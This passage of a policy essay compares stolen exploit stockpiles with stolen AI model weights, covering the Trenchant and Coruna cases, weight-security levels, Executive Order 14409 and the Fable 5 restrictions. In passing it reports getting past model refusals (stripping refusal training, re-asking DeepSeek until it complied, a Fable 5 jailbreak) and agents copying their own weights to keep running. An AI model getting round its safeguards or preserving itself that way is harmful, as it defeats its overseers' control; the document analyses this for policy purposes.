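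According to the CIA's own review, parts of which Senator Wyden released in 2020, the agency didn't notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it. The CIA could only estimate that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The review also concluded that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known.

WikiLeaks held back most of the exploit code, which gave software makers some time. Apple said it had already fixed many of the iPhone flaws. Cisco studied the documents and found a flaw in more than 300 models of network switch. It warned customers within two weeks but didn't release a patch until May.

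### The Trenchant thefts

Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris, sells exploits only to the United States and its allies. When Peter Williams became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024, he had been selling its products to a Russian broker since April 2022. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted stealing eight exploit components. He was sentenced on 24 February 2026.

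Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, but Williams copied files onto a portable hard drive at the Washington and Sydney offices, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*. In October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, the company learned, probably from the FBI, that a foreign broker had some of its tools. It then had Williams oversee the employee who investigated the loss. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly connected a device to the internet. Williams made his last sale in June 2025, days before he met the FBI to discuss the theft, and confessed in August. Prosecutors have not accused Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day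 exploits*.

The contracts show that a buyer of stolen exploits worries about whether the code will work and keep working. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports that the broker promised a first payment once it had confirmed that the code worked, and more if it kept working. In one deal, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Exploits stop working when software changes, and a buyer who can't repair them has to go back to the seller. Someone with a copy of a capable model could try using it to repair them.

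The tools also spread beyond the first buyer. Williams recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold, and he kept selling. The US Treasury says the Russian broker, Operation Zero, resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*.

The court records don't describe the tools, so nobody outside the case can tell how many of the flaws the software makers have fixed, or whether they even know about them. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Williams's lawyer argued for a lighter sentence because the exploits were commercial products, not classified government tools, but people whose devices have the flaws are at risk either way.

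### Coruna

Coruna is a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that form five complete chains and work against iOS versions released from September 2019 to December 2023. An attack only requires the phone's owner to open a web page. The kit then identifies the phone's model and iOS version and picks matching exploits.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows the kit through three users in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company used parts of it against selected targets. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had hidden it on Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year, criminals operating from China put it on many fake finance sites, where it stole cryptocurrency from anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone. Google's researchers say it is unclear how the kit passed from one group to the next.

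Coruna's origin is also unproven. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) says the developer was almost certainly a state and "very likely the United States", though a box on the same page states the American origin as fact. iVerify sells protection against this kind of attack. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. Google's researchers found code comments written in native English, which fits this account but would also fit many other developers.

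Kaspersky's *Coruna* provides the best technical evidence. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had earlier discovered Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones on its own office network. One of Coruna's five kernel exploits is an updated version of one from that campaign, and all five share a framework. This makes it unlikely that somebody assembled Coruna from unrelated stolen parts, but it doesn't identify the developer.

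A well-funded developer, quite possibly an American contractor, probably built Coruna and lost control of it. Williams's sales overlapped with Coruna's development, but no published court record connects him to it. Nobody has said publicly when the original owner learned that others had the kit.

By the time Google first saw Coruna in use, Apple had patched the flaws it needed. The patch for the newest browser flaw came out on 22 January 2024, so the criminals using Coruna at the end of 2025 were relying on n-days nearly two years old. They could still make money because many people had old phones. According to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 16.7.15 and iPadOS 16.7.15* (2026), one fix that newer iPhones received in December 2023 reached the iPhone 8 and iPhone X on 11 March 2026, eight days after Google's report. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 15.8.7 and iPadOS 15.8.7*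 describes a similar delay for the iPhone 6s and iPhone 7, which received a fix from July 2023.

Coruna is weak evidence that AI is putting advanced exploits into the hands of less skilled groups, although a 2026 Atlantic Council commentary cites it to support that claim. Its exploits date from 2023 or earlier, and the only hint of AI is that some comments in the criminals' own add-on look machine-written. The criminals seem to have obtained finished exploits that others had made. That is still a good reason to worry about theft, since the groups that eventually use a stolen tool may be much less careful than the thief.

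### A cache and a copy of the weights

The table sets a stolen cache of exploits beside a copy of the weights of a model that can find flaws and write exploits.

| | Stolen cache | Copied weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long the gain lasts | Until somebody patches the flaws, and longer on devices without the patch | Until defenders fix most of what the model can find, or a freely available model matches it |
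| Whether the owner can cancel it | Largely, by reporting each flaw, if the owner knows what the thief took | No, though the owner can get some flaws fixed before the thief finds them |
| What the thief must add | A way to reach the target, and repairs when the software changes | The same, plus AI chips, a harness, and people to choose targets and check results |
| How easily the owner notices | With difficulty, because the files are usually small and the originals stay in place | Perhaps more easily, because the files are very large, but the originals also stay in place |
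| Whether safeguards survive | There are usually none | Monitoring and account bans do not, and a thief can often remove the model's habit of refusing |

Coruna was nearly ready to use. It had extensive documentation and selected exploits automatically, so the criminals mainly had to supply websites and a program to steal the money. Weights need much more preparation, but the running costs are low for a government. Britain's AI Security Institute spent roughly $85 on each long simulated attack with two of Anthropic's models, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Operation Zero agreed to pay Williams $2 million for a single tool, which would cover more than 20,000 of those runs. The $85 is the price of renting a model from its owner. A thief would have to get the chips, which export controls may make harder, and find engineers who can keep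 a large model running.

The size of the weights gives the owner some chance of catching a theft. If they take up two terabytes, sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 44 hours, and a company can limit or monitor that much traffic. But the CIA may have lost 17 times as much data without noticing for about a year, and a thief who copies the weights onto a portable drive avoids the network altogether.

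The company can't monitor a private copy of its model or ban the person using it. The copy retains its training to refuse requests, but AISI notes that someone who has the weights can often reverse that training. AISI didn't have to do so with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. When it occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

### How quickly each kind of gain fades

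Suppose a thief takes a cache of 100 flaws, and software makers patch them at a constant rate *r* a year. After *t* years, 100 × *e*^(−*rt*) are still unpatched. If *r* is 0.15, close to what RAND's average life of 6.9 years implies, about 86 are left after a year. Mass scanning by AI models might raise *r* to 2, which means an average life of six months and about 14 flaws left after a year.

A thief who copies the weights starts with no flaws and uses the model to find them. In the table, the model finds ten usable flaws in the first month, and makers patch them at the faster rate of 2 a year. In one column it keeps finding ten a month, and in the other its monthly finds halve every six months because defenders with similar models find the flaws first. All of these numbers are invented except the slower patching rate, which roughly follows RAND.

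| Time since the theft | Cache, *r* = 0.15 | Cache, *r* = 2 | Weights, steady finds | Weights, finds halve every six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 96 | 61 | 24 | 20 |
| 6 months | 93 | 37 | 38 | 26 |
| 1 year | 86 | 14 | 52 | 22 |
| 2 years | 74 | 2 | 59 | 9 |

With fast patching, the ageing model's collection becomes larger than the cache between six months and a year after the theft, then shrinks too. With slow patching, at 15 percent a year, it never catches up. It would hold about 59 flaws after one year and 66 after two, compared with 86 and 74 in the cache. A model that kept finding ten a month would have more flaws than the cache after about six months with fast patching and about nine with slow. So when patching is fast, a stolen list loses value quickly, and after a year even an ageing model is worth more. The count also leaves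 out the thief's ability to aim the model at whatever software a particular target uses.

The table also makes the owner's position look better than it is. It omits flaws as soon as they are patched, but criminals were still making money from Coruna's flaws long after Apple had patched them.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

A stolen model gives a thief no special advantage once anyone can download an equally capable one. AISI's July 2026 estimate is the best available measure of how long that takes. AISI tested two leading open-weight models and looked for earlier closed models that did about as well. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost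 seven months earlier.

AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It has more confidence in the results from short tasks than in those from simulated networks, because it has only a few such networks and they have no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

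If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared between August and November. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict this, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. The later evidence is mixed. AISI and its American counterpart tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs in web pages. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed far behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest stages of exploitation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But in the tests by Heldt and colleagues, the open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Opus 5.

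These tests used different models, harnesses and software, so both results could be right. But a browser like Chrome is closer than most software to what a spy agency wants to break into. The Chrome result suggests that stolen weights could stay valuable against the hardest targets after open-weight models have caught up on easier ones. A thief who copies a model before its release also gains extra time, because AISI measures the gap between public releases.

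### What the owner can do afterwards

The owner of a stolen cache should report every flaw in it to the software makers. The retention rule supports this even for very useful flaws, because an adversary already has them. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system in which governments could check whether their secret stockpiles overlap without revealing the contents, and then consider disclosing the flaws they share. Each government would describe a flaw by its type, the affected product and the faulty function. Model weights contain no list of flaws to report or compare.

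The owner's list of flaws to report also has to be complete. In its review, the CIA could not determine how much Schulte had taken, so it was safest to assume he had taken everything. If an owner reports only the flaws it can prove were stolen, the thief can still use any others he took.

After a theft of weights, the owner still has the same model and can try to get ahead of the thief by running it on the most important software, sending the findings to the makers and helping to write patches. In the image library example, with ten easy flaws and ten hard ones, if the owner and the thief each run ten scans, the thief finds about 11.8 flaws on average. The owner finds about 87 percent of those, which leaves the thief with about 1.5 that the owner missed, nearly all of them hard.

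A more patient thief who runs 100 scans finds nearly nine of the ten hard flaws, and about seven of those are still unfixed if the owner stopped at ten scans. If the owner also ran 100 scans, the thief would be left with about one, but the owner would have to do this for every program that matters, while the thief can concentrate on the messaging app.

Maintainers must then patch the flaws the owner finds, and users must install the patches. Suppose the owner scans 60 percent of the software the thief targets, finds 87 percent of the thief's flaws there, gets 70 percent of those fixed in time, and 80 percent of users install the patches. Multiplying these rates gives 29 percent, so the thief keeps about seven tenths of the openings. The 70 percent fix rate is optimistic, since maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by early November 2026, though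 many of those reports were recent.

This assumes that the owner notices the theft quickly. If a company took as long to notice as the CIA did, open-weight models might have caught up before it began to respond, and the thief would have had the model to use during its most useful months without competition from the owner. Giving defenders early access to a new model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, helps because they start repairs whether or not anyone has stolen the weights.

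Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, treat stolen weights as a national security emergency and warn that a theft may seriously weaken the government's ability to respond. They recommend protecting weights before a sufficiently capable model exists, preparing response plans with clear triggers, and holding regular drills. For a model that finds software flaws, a useful plan would list which software to scan first and who would write the patches, because defenders would lose weeks of a short head start if they worked this out after a theft.

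### How well developers protect weights

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each would probably stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs, such as one person with a few days and $1,000.
- SL2 stops a professional who spends several weeks and up to $10,000 looking for an easy way in.
- SL3 stops criminal gangs and insiders, with about ten experts, several months and up to $1 million.
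- SL4 stops routine operations by the most capable states, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million.
- SL5 stops those states' top-priority operations, with perhaps 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

RAND did not think a company could reach SL5 at the time without government help. A model that can replace a stockpile of exploits seems a likely target for the states described in SL4 and SL5. Operation Zero alone promised Williams more than $4 million for eight components, which is more than the entire budget RAND assumes for an SL3 attacker.

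Developers' published security standards are lower than that. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 recommends roughly SL2 for a model that reaches its first threshold for helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lists the controls it expects and doesn't use RAND's numbers. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic aimed to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but did not claim to stop the most sophisticated attackers or insiders who have work access to the systems that process the weights.

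Williams was that kind of insider. He had legitimate access to an isolated network and enough seniority to oversee the inquiry into his own thefts, so an air gap and a manager who seemed loyal were not enough to prevent them. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights would protect against such an insider better than isolation alone. The companies revise their frameworks often, and their protections for the 2026 models may be stronger than these 2025 documents suggest. Outsiders have little way to check, because publishing the details would also help attackers.

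There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of the weights of a highly cyber-capable model, though weaker models have leaked. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week anyone could download them. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of an older model. Both companies found out because the weights appeared in public. A spy agency that copied a model to find software flaws would have good reason to keep the copy secret, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened.

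## Which stockpile rules could be applied to model weights

Since the owner of stolen weights can't make them useless by reporting a flaw, rules for weights have to provide most of their protection before a theft. A government that runs its stockpile carefully restricts who holds the exploits, keeps a list of them, requires approval to use them, reviews them regularly, discloses a flaw unless it has a good reason not to, and reports to its legislature. Most of these rules, though not disclosure, could be adapted to weights.

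### Rules that carry over

Restricted custody is the easiest rule to transfer. A company can limit who may copy the files that hold a model's weights and record every attempt. But an agency can store an exploit until it needs it, whereas a company earns money from weights only while they run on servers for customers. A custody rule for weights therefore has to restrict copying without restricting ordinary use. It also has to address the risk that the model might copy its own weights, which stored exploits don't present. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these advise companies to restrict the ways an agent could keep itself running, such as copying model weights.

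An inventory of exploits names each flaw and the product it affects, so the owner knows what to report after a theft. An inventory of weights would list copies, including versions saved during training and versions held by cloud providers. That would help an investigator trace a leak, but it would not show which flaws the model can find. It would also miss imitations. In distillation, people send a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

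Officials can approve a single operation against one foreign official's phone, but they can't approve every request to a model with millions of users. They would have to approve types of user and purpose instead. Anthropic's access tiers already work roughly like this, although the company sets most of the terms.

The yearly review would need to be more frequent for model weights, such as every three months or whenever a strong open-weight model appears. Restricting a model protects little once anyone can download an equally good one, a point that has recently come after four to seven months. Under a yearly review, a restriction could last five to eight months longer than it was useful.

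Reports to Congress would be simple to adapt. They could state how many copies exist outside the developer's own systems, how many customers have the least restricted access, and how many of the flaws the model found are now fixed. These totals would hardly help a thief. Executive Order 14409, which governs the testing of new models, requires no such reports. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the lack of unclassified reports to Congress and of any role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

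### Publishing weights is not disclosure

Patching the image flaw makes it useless to everyone, including a foreign agency that had also found it. Publishing weights, however, lets everyone who downloads them look for more flaws, and the company can't recall the files. Applying a presumption of disclosure literally to weights would therefore increase the danger it is meant to reduce.

The closest equivalent to disclosing a stockpiled flaw is to use the model to find and repair flaws before more people get access to it, as Project Glasswing did. The presumption in favor of disclosure then applies to the flaws the model finds. This is a weaker remedy, because it fixes only those flaws, and someone has to repeat the search as the software changes.

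Publishing weights can still help defenders, because a volunteer who can't get into a restricted programme could download the model and check the image library. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that American companies release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. The proposal is mainly about competition with Chinese companies, whose models the institute describes as the global default for open-weight AI.

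Publishing a model's weights adds little danger if attackers can already download a model that finds exploits equally well. If no public model comes close, publication gives every attacker that ability on the same day. A sensible presumption would therefore be to keep weights private until an equally capable model is public.

### How closely a model resembles a stockpile

A model and a stockpile can both give their holder secret access to other people's computers. A briefing paper from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns of this risk, noting that models can find unknown flaws and write working exploits with little human help. A thief can copy either one without taking it from its owner, and both create the conflict between offence and defence that the VEP exists to settle.

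The most obvious objection is that a model has many other uses, whereas an iPhone exploit kit has hardly any civilian use. Somebody who asks a model to summarise a contract has no interest in the image flaw. This is a good argument against restricting who may use a model for ordinary work, but a weak one against strict custody of the weights, because people can use the model without a copy of them.

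Private ownership of model weights is no reason to accept weak security, since Trenchant's exploits were commercial products too. The important difference is that Trenchant could support itself by selling only to the United States and its allies, while an AI company under the same limit would lose most of its business.

A stolen model is less useful to a small criminal gang than a finished kit like Coruna because running it requires hardware and staff, but a large intelligence agency can probably get both. A better argument against control is that once attackers can download a comparable open-weight model, restrictions on the original mostly inconvenience its legitimate users. This argument limits how long a restriction should last, though it is weaker for browsers and other difficult targets.

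Model weights resemble an exploit factory more than a stockpile in one way, because destroying the exploits already made doesn't prevent the production of more. This comparison supports guarding the weights and tracking the exploits they are used to produce. But a stolen copy of the weights may be running anywhere, so inspectors and governments might not be able to find it and shut it down as they could a factory.

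A model also resembles a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program malformed input until it crashes. With a fuzzer, an expert normally still has to work out whether a crash is dangerous and write the exploit. Mythos Preview did both itself for FreeBSD. Governments don't treat fuzzers as stockpiles, even though anyone can download one, and defenders use them heavily. That would be a strong argument against applying stockpile rules to models if they only found crashes.

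A team of researchers is the best comparison for deciding what to do with the flaws a model finds. The VEP reviews the flaws that NSA employees find, not the employees themselves. By the same logic, the government would review a model's findings without restricting use of the model. But a thief can copy a model's weights and often remove its refusals, whereas nobody can copy a team, and a researcher can refuse to take part in an abuse or report it. It therefore makes sense to guard the weights as a factory would guard its most valuable machine, and to review the flaws the model finds as the government would review a research team's findings.

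### Model testing under Executive Order 14409

Besides creating Gold Eagle, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 sets up a way to test new models. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified tests of how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director determines whether a model is above a certain threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.

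Developers may then give officials early access for up to 30 days, compared with 90 in a May draft, according to Tom's Hardware. The government and the developer together choose which trusted partners get the model next. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence. It doesn't define "access", which could mean a connection to the company's servers instead of a copy of the weights.

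Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, few employees could use it, and logs would record who did. Those are typical custody rules for a stockpile. As described, they apply only during the government's review, so the company's other copies remain under its own security.

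The framework excludes open-weight models. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding these models. The exclusion makes sense for weights that are already public, but less sense before release, when test results could still lead the developer not to publish them.

The order leaves open what happens to any flaws that officials find during a test. For up to 30 days, the government could be the only outside user of a model that finds flaws no other model can. That is enough time to search a good deal of popular software. The order calls for limits on how officials use the models, and the framework may forbid such a search, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

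The framework's secrecy has drawn the most criticism. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies attended the briefing on it. Smaller and open-source developers worry that the rules will entrench the largest firms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups from both left and right want the government to publish the framework. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that remained open, such as which models the framework covers.

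Hickok gives the main reason for classifying the tests: adversaries could use them to work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. That is a fair reason to hide the test questions, but not to hide who may use a model during the review or what happens to the flaws. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order doesn't classify the framework either.

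The other main objection is that the NSA both helps to test the models and wants to use them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). It could set the threshold low to see more models, or favour trusted partners who are unlikely to patch the systems it targets. There is no sign that the NSA has done either.

The NSA does know more about exploits than most other agencies, and part of its job is to protect military and intelligence networks. It must also consult civilian officials, and the 30-day limit prevents it from holding a model back indefinitely. But those officials have no vote on which models count as dangerous. The order leaves that decision to the NSA's director, whereas the NSA shares decisions about individual flaws with the other agencies on the VEP's board. Moving the decision on models to a civilian official, with the NSA as technical adviser,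 would keep the agency's expertise and remove most of the conflict.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used a different route to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

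The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN identified the partner as Amazon.

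Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The evidence isn't public, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. But if Anthropic was right about the other models, switching off Fable kept very little from attackers. The episode also shows that offensive use is hard to restrict by topic, because a defender and an attacker can begin with the same request.

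Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence to export something. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this letter cited two legal provisions. One covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the letter applied to all foreign nationals. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

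It is doubtful whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user gets answers but not the weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. According to the essay, this argument is weak because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled programs, even though people can reconstruct the source code from them with a lot of work.

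Export control law fits the weights themselves much better, since anyone who receives them has the technology. That makes it a plausible basis for a custody rule. But such a rule would have a serious drawback because, as Rozenshtein notes, it would cut off Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, including researchers who might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

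Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau at Commerce, later told Congress that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk. The VEP allows emergency meetings, and a review could have followed within days, even if officials skipped it at first because a working jailbreak might do harm during the delay. Commerce instead applied fewer formal checks than the VEP applies to a single flaw when it withdrew a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use.

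On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a Semafor report that more than 100 were approved. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, DW reports. A company called Legion Legaltech had sued over the controls on 23 June, but they ended a week later without a ruling on whether they were lawful.

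The letter also put pressure on companies to follow the executive order's voluntary process. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the order. The White House had separately asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government "picking the customers".

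Both Rozenshtein and Anthropic want a law that sets out when the government may block a model. One bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let CISA order companies to add a mechanism to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to CyberScoop. The bill is a response to AI agents that escape their operators' control. It would not help with a stolen copy, because a thief would remove the mechanism.

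### An illustrative equities board for models

In this illustrative design, which no government has proposed, a board reviews who may use a powerful new model and for what. Any flaw the model finds goes to the software's maker unless the board grants an exception. The National Cyber Director chairs the board, and the NSA has one of its ten votes. The board may have no more than ten exceptions in force at a time, and each expires after six months. Nobody may use a flaw while it waits for disclosure. The board reviews its restrictions on users every three months.

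Suppose a company submits a model called Heron. Tests show that it can write better exploits for phones and browsers than any public model. The board receives four requests.

| Who wants Heron, and why | The board's decision | What happens to the flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The volunteers behind the image library, to check their own code | Immediate access | They repair their own flaws and report any in other people's code. |
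| A security company, to test its clients' networks | Access for clients who consent | It reports flaws in other companies' products to their makers. |
| The NSA, to get into a foreign official's phone | Access on a government system, with logs that CISA can inspect | It reports them unless the board grants an exception. |
| The public, for ordinary work | Access after 30 days, with safeguards against writing exploits | The company reports any that it notices. |

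In the first days, Heron finds the image flaw and the flaw in the phone sold mainly in the official's country. The NSA asks to keep both. When CISA reruns the search, Heron finds the image flaw in half the runs and the phone flaw in one of 500. The board doesn't let the NSA keep the image flaw, because others would soon find it and too many people use the app. It lets the NSA use the phone flaw for six months. This part of the design works well, since the board has evidence about rediscovery and only two flaws to discuss.

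The rest of the findings may reach makers too slowly. Suppose Heron finds 1,000 real flaws, the board uses all ten exceptions, and makers can accept 20 reports a week. When the public gets Heron after 30 days, makers have received only about 86 of the 990 reports. After six months, when an open-weight model might match Heron, 470 have still not been sent. The board could send the most dangerous flaws first or delay the public release. But clearing the queue before release would take almost a year, and by then attackers might have a similar model anyway.

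The limit on exceptions is also easy to evade. An agency with Heron could find a flaw on Monday, use it on Tuesday, report it on Friday and do the same the following week, without needing to keep any flaw for years. The rules forbid this, but CISA could detect it only from complete logs of the searches and the operations. Those logs would contain thousands of unconfirmed flaws, and the NSA would be reluctant to show another agency its targets.

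The board would have even less control over customers. A contract could require the security company to report every flaw it finds in other people's products, but to check compliance, Heron's developer would have to read the company's confidential work for its clients. Some customers would move to a developer that didn't have this requirement.

The government also could not create this board by extending Executive Order 14409, which rules out compulsory approval. The board would need a new law or the developer's agreement, and it would have no power over foreign developers, thieves or people running open-weight models. The design is therefore better suited to controlling what American agencies do with a model than to controlling the worldwide supply of exploits. That narrower control would still be useful, because the VEP already covers the flaws those agencies hold, and the board would give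 it a record of what their models had found.

### Cancelling exploits that several states hold

Governments could also try to reduce their stockpiles together. Reinhold and colleagues designed ExTRUST to find overlaps between the secret stockpiles of states that don't trust each other, and expected perhaps five states to take part. They assume that a state knows a secret flaw also endangers its own systems, and that it will be more willing to give up a flaw that another state already has.

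A computer turns each state's description of a flaw into a fixed-length code, called a hash, which matches the hash of any identical description. In a simple version, the states put their hashes in a shared record and look for matches. But a state could guess likely descriptions, compute their hashes and compare them with its own copy of the record without the other states knowing.

The better version hides each state's list from the others. The states' computers compare the lists jointly, using multi-party computation. Each state attaches two secret keys to every flaw it enters. The calculation returns one key if another state has the same flaw and the other key if none does. A state learns that it has a match but not which state it matches. It can then report the flaw to the maker, making the exploit less useful to both states.

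A match depends on both states describing the flaw in the same way. That could be difficult for commercial software, because the description includes the name of the faulty function, which compiled programs often leave out. Reinhold and colleagues accept that the system will miss some matches, but they worry more about false matches, because a state that gave up a flaw nobody else had would probably stop taking part.

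States can also cheat. Reinhold and colleagues warn that in the simple version, a state could enter a flaw it had only guessed at, to learn whether a rival holds it or to trick the rival into disclosing it. The joint calculation prevents private guessing, but it doesn't reveal why a state has entered a flaw. A capable model makes this probing easier. A state could use one to search the messaging app, enter 50 real flaws it has no plans to use, and learn which ones someone else is keeping.

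When flaws are easy to replace, states are more willing to cancel one by reporting it, but doing so achieves less. In the image library example, two states that each run ten scans have about 10.3 of their 11.8 flaws in common, so reporting the shared ones leaves each state with only about 1.5. This reduction may not last, because a better model or a new version of the library could replace the lost flaws within weeks.

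Each state could also have predicted most of those matches by rerunning its own model, without joining ExTRUST. About 10 of the 10.3 shared flaws are easy to find, and a careful agency would report those anyway. ExTRUST adds most for hard flaws, which a state might wrongly believe that it alone has found, but in this example the states share an average of only about 0.3 of these. The proposal can therefore still be useful when exploits are easy to find, but more as a check on unusual flaws than as a way to shrink whole stockpiles.

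It offers no way to cancel the models, because two states with equally capable weights could agree to delete them, but neither could be sure that the other hadn't kept a copy.
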